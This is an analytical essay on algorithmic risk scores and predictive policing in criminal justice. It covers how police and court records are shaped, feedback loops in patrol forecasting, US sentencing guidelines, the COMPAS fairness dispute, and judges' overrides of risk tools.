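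In an extreme case of researchers forgetting where a label comes from, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained programs in 2016 on photographs of 1,856 people, some of them convicted criminals. They reported that three facial features, including the curvature of the lips, distinguished the criminals. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach a course on misleading uses of data, suggested that the programs had mostly detected who was smiling. Wu and Zhang later conceded that treating a conviction as the plain truth about a person had been a serious oversight.

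This argument is easy to overstate. Political definitions of crime aren't necessarily arbitrary, and hardly anyone thinks murder or burglary is a crime only because the powerful say so. Residents of poor districts report crimes and often want more police. Završnik regards under-policing as an even more serious problem than over-policing, because it leaves some offences and some victims without attention. The gap between recorded crime and the offences people actually commit varies by type of crime, and measuring it takes evidence.

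### From a story to a set of entries

Other critics would object to a score even if every entry behind it were accurate. The title of the Norwegian criminologist Katja Franko Aas's 2004 article, *From narrative to database*, describes the change that worries her. A narrative connects events, so it can explain that Tom missed his hearing because his mother was in hospital, whereas a database stores "one missed hearing in the past two years" without the reason.

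Her book, *Sentencing in the Age of Information* (2005), extends the point to a group of tools that includes risk assessment instruments and sentencing guidelines. Franko Aas says these tools have "Macintosh traits", after the computer, because they offer the user a menu of ready-made answers. One chapter is called "Data-Vidual", a pun on "individual" that describes a person who exists for the court as a set of data entries. Završnik similarly argues in *Algorithmic justice* (2021) that the new tools abolish "subjectivity and case-specific narratives" and weaken the safeguards of criminal procedure.

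Justice partly requires courts to treat like cases alike, and a formula is very good at that. It also requires that a person get what he deserves for what he did, which would matter even if he were the only defendant in the world. His reasons bear directly on what he deserves, so a sentencing judge who knows only the entries can compare Tom with other people but can't say much about what Tom deserves.

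Relying on prediction can also lead people to neglect explanation. In *Is Big Data challenging criminology?*, Chan and Bennett Moses (2016) use predictive policing to test the claim that researchers will stop asking "why" and ask only "what". Suppose a program marks a street as likely to have burglaries this week. The cause might be broken street lamps, a row of empty houses or one prolific burglar. A patrol car may deter burglary for an evening whatever the cause, so the forecast can be useful without an explanation. But a council that wants fewer burglaries next year has to know which cause to address.

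*Technologically Distorted Conceptions of Punishment*, a 2019 article by the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin, claims that sentencing tools gradually change the ideas behind punishment in ways that help preserve mass incarceration. For instance, a court might slide from "this man is unlikely to reoffend" to "this man deserves a lighter sentence", although the two have little to do with each other. This shift is plausible but hard to measure, and none of these writers shows how often it happens. Courts also didn't always hear the full story before they had computers. The judges in the British study described earlier often based their decisions on just two facts.

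The political scientist Virginia Eubanks gives more concrete evidence in *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes how Indiana replaced local welfare caseworkers with an online system and call centres. Under the new rules, a missing signature or missed phone call could count as "failure to cooperate" and end a claim. Between 2006 and 2008 the state refused more than a million applications, 54% more than in the three years before. The local caseworkers had known that some applicants were ill or deaf or had lost a letter, and had found ways to keep their claims open. Eubanks concludes that justice sometimes depends on an official's ability to bend a rule or reinterpret it in light of someone's circumstances. Indiana's system was also badly run, so it is hard to say how much of the harm came from the loss of discretion.

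### The argument, premise by premise

These writers don't all defend the same position, but their claims fit together into one argument.

1. Every police or court record depends on someone's choices about what to record, in which category and for what purpose.
2. Political decisions about what is a crime, and whose crimes to pursue, shape those choices.
3. A record therefore has no settled meaning in a particular case until someone interprets it.
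4. A formula applies an interpretation that its designers fixed in advance, and it can't revise that interpretation when a case doesn't fit.
5. Some cases don't fit, and deciding them justly means rereading the record or bending the rule.
6. When the state takes away a person's liberty, someone who can be held to account must give reasons for it.

*Conclusion:* a human being must interpret the record and make the decision in each case.

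Premises 1 and 2 are about measurement, and researchers can check them against how police and courts keep records. Premises 3, 4 and 5 are about meaning, though premise 5 also relies on a view of what justice is. Premise 6 is about legitimacy, so no accuracy figure could prove or disprove it. Someone who accepts it can grant that formulas predict better and still want a judge.

Each premise is at least defensible, but together they don't establish the conclusion. Even if records need interpreting, the interpreter doesn't have to be in the courtroom. The PSA's designers interpreted missed hearings once, for everyone, when they decided not to count hearings missed because the defendant was in jail. They could also add an exception for family emergencies, which would make the formula fairer to Tom without giving any judge more discretion.

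Cases that don't fit the formula show only that defendants need some way out of it. A county could let the score decide by default and give anyone who objects a hearing before a judge. To justify a human decision in every case, the critics must also show that officials who are free to depart from the formula will mostly do so in the right cases. Meehl's followers deny this, saying that experts see exceptions, or "broken legs", far too often.

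The critics have a stronger argument in accountability, because it doesn't depend on how well anyone predicts. Judges must give reasons, which courts publish under the judge's name. Bennett Moses and Chan warn that a judge who can point to an opaque tool built by others becomes less answerable for the result. But a legislature that enacts a public formula is also accountable, to voters, and a judge who signs whatever the tool recommends gives no useful reasons. The critics therefore have to add that someone must answer to the defendant himself about his own case. That seems right to many lawyers, since a defendant can tell a judge what she has misunderstood about him but can't reopen a vote in the legislature. However, this is a moral claim and needs its own defence.

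Courts can still use data. Bennett Moses and Chan describe how judges in New South Wales consult a database of past sentences. The judges treat the records much like precedents, rather than using them to build a formula that would produce a sentence for each case. They look up similar offenders, ask how the present one differs, and explain the sentence in open court. Either side can then appeal. Judges accepted the database largely because it fitted the way they already reasoned.

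### The judge's evidence needs interpreting too

Defenders of formulas reply that if arrest records are skewed, they are just as skewed when a judge reads them, and most of the critics' examples don't address this. The judge sees the same list of convictions as the program, along with a police report written by one officer and a recommendation from a prosecutor who wants to win the case. She also sees the defendant, whose flat voice might mean indifference, fear or a sleepless night in a cell. She has to interpret all of this, just as someone has to interpret a spreadsheet, but she doesn't have to disclose how much weight she gave each part.

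Stories can also mislead. Officials may find an account convincing because the teller resembles them or has a good lawyer, and a caseworker with discretion can bend a rule for one applicant and not for the next. Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to computers, has described disadvantaged African Americans who would rather face a computerised judge than a human one. They had good reason to doubt that discretion would work in their favour. Anyone who argues that justice needs interpretation has to explain why these people are wrong or show how officials can interpret cases without prejudice.

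### What happened when Congress limited judges' discretion

The United States took discretion away from judges and then gave much of it back. Until the 1980s, federal judges could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum. Law-and-order conservatives objected that some judges were lenient, and some civil rights activists objected that judges were biased. Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act in 1984, and binding guidelines took effect in 1987. Judges use a table to find the sentencing range, with 43 rows for levels of seriousness and six columns for categories of criminal history. A first offender at level 20, for example, faces 33 to 41 months.

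In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that binding sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were raising sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The Court made the guidelines advisory, and decisions in 2007 made it harder for appeal courts to overturn a judge who departed from them. Mandatory minimum sentences, which Congress sets in separate laws, stayed in force.

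The guidelines mainly grade the seriousness of an offence, so they aren't a prediction formula. But they are a large-scale test of what happens when a fixed reading of the record replaces a judge's own reading.

Judges' sentences became more alike under the guidelines. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith (1999) compared the average sentences of judges who drew their cases from the same pool. The difference between two typical judges fell from about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87 to about 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93, when the guidelines were in force. After *Booker* the gap widened again. Crystal Yang (2014) studied nearly 400,000 defendants and found that a relatively harsh judge added 2.8 months to a sentence while the guidelines were binding and 5.9 months after the decisions of 2007. The two studies measure the gap differently, so their figures can't be joined into one series,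 but both found smaller differences between judges when the guidelines were binding.

The evidence on race is more disputed. The US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, compared Black and white men with similar recorded offences and criminal histories. Black men's sentences were 5.5% longer in 2003–04, when the rules were at their strictest, 15.2% longer in the years just after *Booker*, and 19.5% longer between December 2007 and September 2011. Jeffery Ulmer, Michael Light and John Kramer (2011) objected that 2003–04 was an unusual starting point. With a different model, they found that the gap in sentence length after *Booker* was similar to the gap in the 1990s, although Black men had become more likely to go to prison at all. In a separate 2015 study, Yang estimated that *Booker* increased the gap by almost two months. Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi (2013) looked for a sudden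 change around the date of the decision and found no good evidence that it had increased the gap.

Starr and Rehavi also questioned the way most studies compare people convicted of the same offence, because a prosecutor chose that offence. When they followed federal cases from arrest onwards, they found that Black defendants received sentences almost 10% longer than those of comparable white defendants arrested for the same crimes. Prosecutors' initial choice of charges explained most of the difference. The odds of facing a charge with a mandatory minimum sentence were 1.75 times as high for Black defendants. Mandatory minimum laws restrict judges but leave prosecutors free to choose the charge, and prosecutors rarely have to explain that choice in public.

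Cocaine sentencing law supports the critics most clearly. Under a 1986 statute, 5 grams of crack carried the same five-year minimum sentence as 500 grams of powder cocaine, although the two are forms of the same drug. More than 80% of the people sentenced for crack offences were Black. A judge who applied this rule with perfect consistency added no noise, but the outcome was still grossly unequal because Congress had built the inequality into the categories. Congress reduced the 100-to-1 ratio to 18 to 1 in 2010.

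This history supports premises 1 and 2. Fixed rules didn't take politics out of sentencing, and much of the discretion moved to where fewer people could see it. The history gives less support to the extra premise that the critics need. When judges regained their discretion, their sentences diverged more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were mostly correcting the same bad results. Some of them surely were, since many judges had objected to the crack rule for years, but returning discretion to judges in general was an imprecise way to fix that rule.

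### Giving up prediction

Some critics question whether courts and police should predict what individuals will do at all, no matter who makes the prediction. If the record is skewed and people are poor at correcting it, courts and police could stop making these forecasts. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt made the best-known case for this in *Against Prediction* (2007). He accepts that a forecast may be accurate, and his central argument concerns how people respond when police act on it.

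Suppose a city has two groups of 10,000 people, and police can make 2,000 searches. Members of group A offend at twice the rate of group B, so police who follow a forecast search them more. The invented figures below assume that the extra searches reduce offending in group A only slightly, perhaps because its members have few other ways to earn money, while offending in group B rises by a larger amount because people notice that the police have left.

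| | Equal searches | Searches follow the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Searches of A and B | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,500 and 500 |
| Offenders in A and B | 1,000 and 500 | 900 and 700 |
| All offenders | 1,500 | 1,600 |
| Offenders caught in A and B | 100 and 50 | 135 and 35 |
| All offenders caught | 150 | 170 |

Crime has gone up, even though the policy looks like a success because the police catch more offenders. In general, moving searches from group B to group A increases crime whenever it encourages more offending in B than it prevents in A. Even if the police know which group offends more, they can't predict whether this will happen without also knowing how strongly each group reacts to being policed, which a forecast doesn't show.

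The table also shows what Harcourt calls the ratchet effect. Group A now accounts for 56% of offenders but 79% of those caught. Anyone who later reads the arrest records will think group A more criminal than it is, and a program trained on them would recommend still more searches of group A, starting a feedback loop. Harcourt's remaining objection is close to Eaglin's. He thinks the availability of predictions has changed what people consider a just punishment, so that courts punish people for what they might do. He proposes a presumption against prediction, with police selecting people at random for searches where they can.

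The argument about crime rates is valid, but its strength depends on how responsive each group is to deterrence, which researchers rarely know. If people in group A were more responsive, following the forecast would reduce crime. The argument is also weaker in settings where deterrence matters less. For example, a court that uses a score to decide who gets a text message about their next hearing doesn't give anyone else a reason to miss theirs. The ratchet effect is a stronger part of the case because it doesn't depend on how people respond.

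Many reformers would rather repair the tools with fairer formulas, published weights and regular audits. In *Predictive Algorithms in Justice Systems and the Limits of Tech-Reformism*, Ugwudike (2022) doubts that this is enough. The algorithms process large volumes of administrative data, such as arrest records, and technical repairs don't change the social conditions that produced those records. Mölders (2021) regards reoffending scores as a clear case of "solutionism", the habit of offering technology as the answer to a social problem. He argues that such tools create new problems that even their supporters want to solve by social means. Neither argument shows that a repaired tool would do worse than an unaided judge, which may matter more to a defendant in jail than where the data came from.

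Abandoning the formula wouldn't end prediction. In many places, bail depends on whether the defendant is likely to return to court, and a judge without a score has to make her own guess. To end prediction, a legislature would have to make release depend on the charge alone, roughly as Harris County's automatic release rule does for misdemeanours. This is much harder for serious charges, because a court that ignored risk would have to release everyone accused of attempted murder until trial or detain them all, including the innocent.

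## What police and court records measure and what they leave open

Critics are right that people's choices, some of them political, shape every police and court record, but this doesn't show how misleading the records are. Official statistics and a handful of experiments give a better idea, and the extent of the problem varies a lot by offence.

### From a burglary to a conviction

Suppose an American woman comes home to find her back window broken and her laptop gone. Police will record the burglary only if someone reports it. Many victims don't report crimes because they think the matter is trivial, doubt that police can help or fear reprisals. Every year, the US government interviews a large sample of people about crimes they have suffered, including those not reported to police. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates from these interviews that 40.7% of burglaries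 were reported to police.

American police cleared 17.4% of reported property crimes in 2025, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). Clearing a crime means arresting someone for it or closing the case for an exceptional reason, such as the suspect's death. Police hear about 41 of every 100 burglaries, so if they clear burglaries at the same rate as other property crimes, they clear about 7. Fewer than 7 lead to a conviction, because prosecutors drop some of those cases and courts acquit some of the defendants. These numbers are rough, since the two sources cover different years and only the FBI counts burglaries of businesses.

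In England and Wales, 9.1% of recorded thefts, a category that includes burglary, led to a charge in the year to March 2026, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026). Police closed 69.4% of theft cases without identifying a suspect. Among crimes with a victim, about one charge in eight was for a different offence from the one police first recorded.

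The chance of a charge also changes from year to year. For crimes with a victim, it fell from 11.1% in the year to March 2016 to 4.6% in the year to March 2022, then rose to 7.3% by 2026. Someone who offended at a steady rate throughout would have collected charges much more slowly around 2022, and a formula that counts charges or convictions would have wrongly shown an improvement in their behaviour.

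Totals can mislead in the same way. According to *Criminal justice statistics March 2026*, police in England and Wales recorded 5.24 million crimes other than fraud in the latest year, up 34% from 3.90 million a decade earlier. Yet the national victim survey shows that crime against individuals and households generally fell over that decade, with fraud a notable exception. The Office for National Statistics, which publishes the survey, attributes much of the increase in recorded crime to better recording. For example, recorded robbery rose by 10% in the year to June 2026, mainly because police got better at recording robberies of businesses, while robberies of personal property fell by 7%. The Office concludes that police figures are a better guide to police activity than to trends in crime, a view very close to that of critical criminologists.

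Surveys also have errors. In the American survey, the share of robberies reported to police rose from 42% to 73% in one year, which is hard to believe. The survey tested a new questionnaire on half its sample in 2024, so the estimates for less common crimes are based on fewer cases than usual.

### When missing records mislead

A record with large gaps can still be fair. If police solved a random 7 of every 100 burglaries, frequent burglars would still have longer records, on average, than occasional ones. The record becomes unfair when people who behave alike have different chances of getting into it.

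Suppose Carl and Ben each commit three thefts in a year. Police patrol Carl's neighbourhood more heavily, so each of his thefts carries a 20% chance of arrest, compared with 5% for each of Ben's. Carl's chance of at least one arrest is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, and Ben's is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. A risk assessment instrument that gave the two men exactly these probabilities would be perfectly calibrated for arrest, and a validation study that also used arrests would show no error. But a judge who read the scores as a measure of offending would wrongly conclude that Carl commits more than three times as much crime as Ben. Arrest is an imperfect proxy for offending because the chance of arrest depends on where police patrol, and because some people who are arrested have committed no offence.

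The proxy is better for some crimes than for others. Tapp and Coen estimate that police hear about 75% of car thefts but only 25% of other thefts from households, perhaps because insurers want a police report before they pay for a car. Police hear about roughly 60% of violent crimes more serious than simple assault, and the FBI reports that police cleared 47.4% of the violent crimes they knew about. Multiplying these two rates gives an estimate of up to 29 serious violent crimes in 100 ending in clearance, compared with about 5 property crimes in 100. This is a reason to prefer instruments that predict violent arrests separately, as the PSA does. Rape is an exception. Only 3.4% of the rapes that police in England and Wales recorded in the latest year had led to a charge by the end of that year. The Home Office expects that share to rise, because rape cases that end in a charge take 438 days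 on average to reach that point.

Missed court dates are probably the most reliable outcome in the field, because court staff record absences directly, without relying on a call to the police or a patrol in the right place. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe both missed hearings and later offending as comparatively clear benchmarks for testing predictions. That seems right for missed hearings but generous for offending, which studies mostly observe through arrests and convictions. Clerks make mistakes about hearings too, and outcomes exist only for defendants whom a judge released. Even a complete attendance record doesn't give the reason for an absence, so a man whose summons went to an old address is recorded the same way as one who fled the state.

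Drug possession, at the other extreme, has no victim to report it to police or in a victim survey. Police often record the offence only because they have caught the offender. Researchers who want to know how well drug arrests reflect drug use therefore have to look outside criminal justice statistics.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) estimated the number of drug users in each square of a map of Oakland, California, and compared the estimates with police records of drug arrests in 2010. They made the estimates by applying a national health survey on drug use to a synthetic population, an invented set of residents who match the real city demographically.

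Drug arrests clustered around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and have low incomes. These areas had about 200 times as many arrests as the rest of the city, although estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland. Lum and Isaac then fed the police data into PredPol's published algorithm and counted how often it would have marked each square for extra patrols in 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, even though the survey suggested the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

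To test for a feedback loop, they added the assumption that officers find more crime where they spend more time. Every day they increased the number of recorded crimes by 20% in the places the algorithm had targeted, and gave the algorithm the new total to learn from. The gap between its predictions for targeted and untargeted places widened steadily. They wrote that such software is "predicting future policing, not future crime".

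PredPol replied in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it left drug crime out of its forecasts because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Others objected that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. Lum answers in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. The distinction between reports and arrests hardly matters for drug offences, since most drug crime reports probably begin with an officer finding drugs.

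The health survey is also an imperfect measure. It applies national patterns of drug use to one city, and it counts only users, while police also arrest dealers, who may well be more concentrated in a few places. Still, it would take an enormous concentration of dealers to explain a 200-fold difference. Lum and Isaac give good evidence that drug records are unfit for forecasting, but much weaker evidence about forecasts of burglary and car theft, which PredPol was selling.

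### How patrols can shape the data

The feedback loop is easier to see with only two districts. North and South have the same amount of crime, but because of past patrols, police have recorded 60 incidents in North and 40 in South. Suppose police find ten genuine incidents a day across both districts. The table gives the expected records after ten days under several arrangements.

| Arrangement | North | South | North's share |
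|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Patrols follow the recorded shares | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| All patrols go to the district with the most records | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Patrols follow the shares, and residents also report five incidents a day in each district | 168 | 132 | 56% |
| Patrols follow the shares, and analysts reweight what patrols find | 160 | 140 | 53% |

When patrols follow the recorded shares, North gets 60% of the patrols, and police find six incidents a day there and four in South. The records grow, but the expected shares stay the same, so more data never correct the original mistake. When all the patrols go to North, police find ten incidents a day there and none in South, and after ten days North appears to have four times as much crime as South. An analyst who saw only the final figures might conclude that the department had picked the right district.

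Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved general versions of these results using an urn model, a standard tool in probability theory. The urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, red for one district and black for the other. Each day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the officer goes to the district that matches its colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes in.

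If crime is equal in the two districts, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose only parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls, so it doesn't depend on the true crime rate. With 60 red and 40 black balls at the start, the long-run share averages 60% and falls between 50% and 69% about 95% of the time. The model is therefore very unlikely to settle on equal crime rates for the two districts.

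The result is more extreme when crime rates differ. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the district with 11%. This can take a very long time. A rough calculation from the model suggests that if both districts start with 100 records, the busier one will have twice as many as the other only after the quieter one has passed 100,000. The shift happens faster when the difference in crime rates is larger. Ensign and colleagues used a version of the model that gradually discounts old records to simulate 1,000 days in two Oakland regions with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. All the patrols ended up in the busier region, which should have received 56.7% of them.

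Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. In the table, five reports a day from each district bring North's share down to 56% after ten days, and it would be about 52% after a hundred. Ensign and colleagues show that reports don't completely remove the error when crime rates differ, but the remaining error can be small. Their formula gives the busier Oakland region about 60% of patrols instead of 57% if reports and police discoveries count equally and both follow the true crime rates.

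That reassuring result holds only if residents of both districts report crime at the same rate. Suppose people in South trust the police less and report half as many incidents, 2.5 a day instead of five. North's share then climbs towards 67%, although crime is still equal. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) summarises a simulation of Bogotá in which Akpinar and colleagues found the same problem. Even though the software learned only from victims' reports, it predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims rarely went to the police. Such bias leads police to neglect those districts, which harms victims whom patrols might have protected.

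Reweighting is a more direct fix. If North gets 60% of patrols and those patrols find six incidents, an analyst divides six by 0.6 and records ten. In South, four divided by 0.4 also gives ten. The records now grow equally, and the original imbalance fades. Ensign and colleagues get the same effect by discarding some of the incidents that police discover, with those from heavily patrolled districts more likely to be dropped. When they applied this to PredPol's inputs, its predictions stayed near the correct ratio instead of varying widely from one run to the next.

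This repair is easy to make and doesn't require access to the software's internals, but it works only if police patrol every district at least occasionally, because nobody can reweight incidents in a place where officers never go. It also can't correct for crimes that residents don't report. Ensign and colleagues say that their solutions might fail if reports and discoveries don't track true crime, and the American survey suggests that they fall far short of doing so for most thefts.

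### The Los Angeles field trial

A field trial can show whether what is possible in urn models and simulations happened in practice. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses data from an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The source of the boxes was picked at random, either the algorithm behind PredPol or the division's own crime analyst, and officers didn't know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

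Across 510 days, the researchers found no significant difference in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested (p = 0.70). A p-value that high means a gap this size would be common even if the software had no effect on who was arrested. The difference was also not significant when they looked only at arrests inside the boxes (p = 0.40).

Police made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts' boxes, although total arrests in the divisions did not rise. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of crimes in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per reported crime were about the same under both methods in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in the third. The explanation is reasonable, but residents of the algorithm's boxes still saw more arrests there.

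The trial was well suited to detecting a sudden change in who gets arrested when software replaces an analyst. It found none, which is evidence against the claim that such software immediately makes policing much more discriminatory. But as The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, points out, PredPol's founders conducted the research, and it compared the software with human analysts. If the analysts' maps already sent too many patrols to Latino neighbourhoods and the software did the same, the trial would have found no change. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the arrests themselves were biased.

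The design also made a feedback loop hard to detect. The same divisions used the algorithm on some days and analysts on others, chosen at random, so both methods could draw on records that both had helped to create. Any distortion that built up over the months would probably have affected both methods similarly. The researchers also counted only arrests, so they would have missed an increase in stops and searches that did not lead to an arrest. They think such an increase is unlikely, because a smaller share of stops would then have had to end in arrest, but they had no data to rule it out.

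Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to software that uses only time and place to predict a few crimes that victims usually report. They say pessimism may be warranted about systems that learn from arrests or from offences that police can choose to ignore. Lum and Isaac largely agree with them on that point, though the public argument between the two camps has sometimes hidden this.

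Semsar and colleagues studied the long-run question that the Los Angeles trial left open, but only in simulation. They replayed 300 days of Baltimore's 2019 crime records to compare PredPol with traditional hot spot policing, which sends officers wherever recorded crime has been densest. An officer had a 50% chance of detecting each crime in the neighbourhood, and the software learned each night from what officers had detected. The researchers ran eight versions, varying the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported any crimes.

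On average over the period, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight versions and had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods' shares of police in five. Both methods became more unequal as they learned from their own results. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol is fairer in the short term but amplifies bias faster. However, in five versions, the racial gap in police numbers grew fastest under hot spot policing based on the previous month's records, the method closest to ordinary practice.

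Some versions of the Baltimore simulation sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods, the reverse of the Oakland result. The direction of the bias appears to depend on the city, so a police force can't assume that results from another city apply to its own. The simulation also treats the crimes that police recorded as the true pattern of crime, so it leaves out any offences that Baltimore's police overlooked in some neighbourhoods in 2019.

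### Choices that accurate records leave open

Even with a complete and truthful record of every crime and missed hearing, officials would still have to decide what to predict. Tom got 7 points for risk of a new arrest but only 2 for risk of a new violent arrest, so a county worried about any further offence would have reason to watch him closely, while one worried only about violence could send him home. Officials would also have to choose a period, because a defendant who is unlikely to offend in the two months before trial may be fairly likely to do so within five years.

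Then they need a threshold. Imagine that detaining someone always prevents the offence he would have committed, and that the only cost of detention that matters is the harm to people who would have stayed out of trouble. Detention is then worthwhile when the risk is higher than

harm of a needless detention / (harm of a needless detention + harm of an offence)

If a needless detention and the offence are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. Someone who thinks the detention is four times as bad should detain only when the risk reaches 80%, while someone who thinks the offence is nine times as bad should do so at 10%. Better data would make the risk estimate more accurate, but people would still have to judge how a month in jail compares with a stolen car. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also ask whether a court should use a lower threshold for violent crime, which would follow from the formula because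 the harm is greater.

Officials must also decide which facts about a person the formula may use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that a formula that leaves out gender may overpredict reoffending by women, since women reoffend less often than men with the same record. Including gender would make the predictions for women more accurate, but it would give a man a higher score simply for being a man. Leaving out race doesn't make a formula neutral either. Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white defendants, so a formula that adds points for youth, as the PSA does, gives them to Black defendants more often.

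### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over fairness in this field began in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published "Machine Bias". Its reporters had obtained COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

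| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the tool's errors. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who reoffended, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

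Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied in July that ProPublica had used the wrong test. A judge doesn't yet know who will reoffend, so she needs to know how likely a defendant with a given score is to do so. By that standard, a flag meant roughly the same for both groups, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants were arrested again.

Both sides calculated their figures correctly, but they used different measures. When two groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect instrument cannot make all of those measures equal across the groups.

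### Why the error rates conflict

Showing this requires two more measures. Precision, the measure Northpointe used, is the share of flagged people who later have the predicted outcome. The detection rate is the share of people with that outcome whom the instrument had flagged. Suppose an instrument's precision and detection rate are both 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and that half of group A and 30% of group B are later arrested again.

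| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People arrested again | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged, at a precision of 60% | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged but not arrested again | 200 | 120 |
| People not arrested again | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The instrument treats the groups identically by Northpointe's standard, yet among people who are not arrested again, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B. Group A has more people who will be arrested again, so the instrument has to flag more people to find 60% of them. At the same precision, flagging more people produces more mistaken flags, and group A has fewer people who will not be arrested again, so each of them is more likely to be flagged by mistake.

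The general relation, which the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017, is

false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × detection rate

where the base rate is the share of a group that goes on to the event. If precision and the detection rate are the same in both groups but the base rate isn't, the false positive rates have to differ. The only ways out are an instrument that never flags anyone wrongly and one that never detects anyone. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for calibrated scores at about the same time.

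A court can choose which measure to equalise, but equalising one makes another worse. To lower group A's false positive rate to 17% while keeping precision at 60%, the instrument would have to detect only about 26% of the people in group A who are arrested again. Raising group B's rate to 40% at the same precision is impossible, because the instrument would need to detect 140% of the people in group B who are arrested again. Programmers can train a formula to meet either kind of fairness, but somebody has to tell them which one.

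Each measure matters most to a different person. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble cares about the false positive rate, because it is the chance that someone like him will be flagged by mistake. A judge deciding how much to trust a flag cares about precision. A neighbour worried about burglary may care most about the detection rate.

The conflict also depends on the records, because the base rates in the COMPAS dispute are rates of arrest. Some of the 12-point gap between Black and white defendants in Broward County may come from heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods, as with Carl and Ben. If so, some white defendants counted as false positives had offended without getting caught, and a flag on a white defendant was right more often than the 59% in the table suggests. Nobody knows how large this effect is. Accurate records would remove the conflict if the two groups offended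 at the same rate, but it would remain if their rates differed at all.

The same arithmetic applies to judges who decide without a score. If a judge's decisions to jail people were equally precise for both groups and caught the same share of the dangerous people in each, she would also jail a larger share of the harmless people in the group with the higher base rate. Her errors are much harder to count than a score's because she rarely records a prediction that anyone could check.

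## Judges who are given a risk score

When a judge receives a risk score, researchers can count how often she departs from the tool's recommendation. In many courts the tool only makes a recommendation and the judge decides, and there is a good argument for this arrangement. The tool weighs recorded facts more consistently than the judge does, but only the judge hears things that nobody recorded. Together they might do better than either alone.

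Suppose a formula's estimates of risk typically miss by 10 percentage points because the record lacks some relevant facts, and a judge's typically miss by 12 because of random variation in judgment. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two estimates will typically miss by √(10² + 12²) / 2, or about 7.8 points, which is less than either alone. The gain shrinks when the judge and the formula tend to make the same mistakes, as they may when both rely on the same arrest record. In this example, the average is no better than the formula alone once the correlation between their errors reaches about 0.65.

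Judges usually read the formula's recommendation and then follow or override it, rather than averaging its estimate with their own. A judge who overrides mostly because of facts like the illness of Tom's mother will improve on the formula, but one who overrides mostly because she is tired or the charge sounds alarming will put back the noise that the formula had removed.

### Reading an override

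Suppose a tool rates 200 defendants as having a 40% risk of missing court and recommends detaining them. The judge releases them all, and 50 of them, or 25%, miss a hearing. If 40% was the right figure for people with these records, and she had picked these 200 at random from such people, about 80 would have missed one. In 95% of random groups, the number would be between 66 and 94. Chance would very rarely produce a number as low as 50, so the judge seems to have had information that the tool didn't have.

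If 80 of the 200 had missed court, her choices would have been no better than a random draw. She may have had reasons for releasing these people, but those reasons would not have helped her predict who would come back. A rate above 40% would be worse, because it would suggest that she mistook signs of higher risk for signs of lower risk.

Even the 25% figure doesn't prove that she chose well. Suppose she saw 500 people with this score, released 200 and detained 300. The invented figures below illustrate two explanations that fit what happened to the people she released.

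| | The judge has private information | The tool overstates the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Released, and missed court | 50 of 200 (25%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Detained, but would have missed court | 150 of 300 (50%) | 75 of 300 (25%) |
| Everyone with this score | 200 of 500 (40%) | 125 of 500 (25%) |

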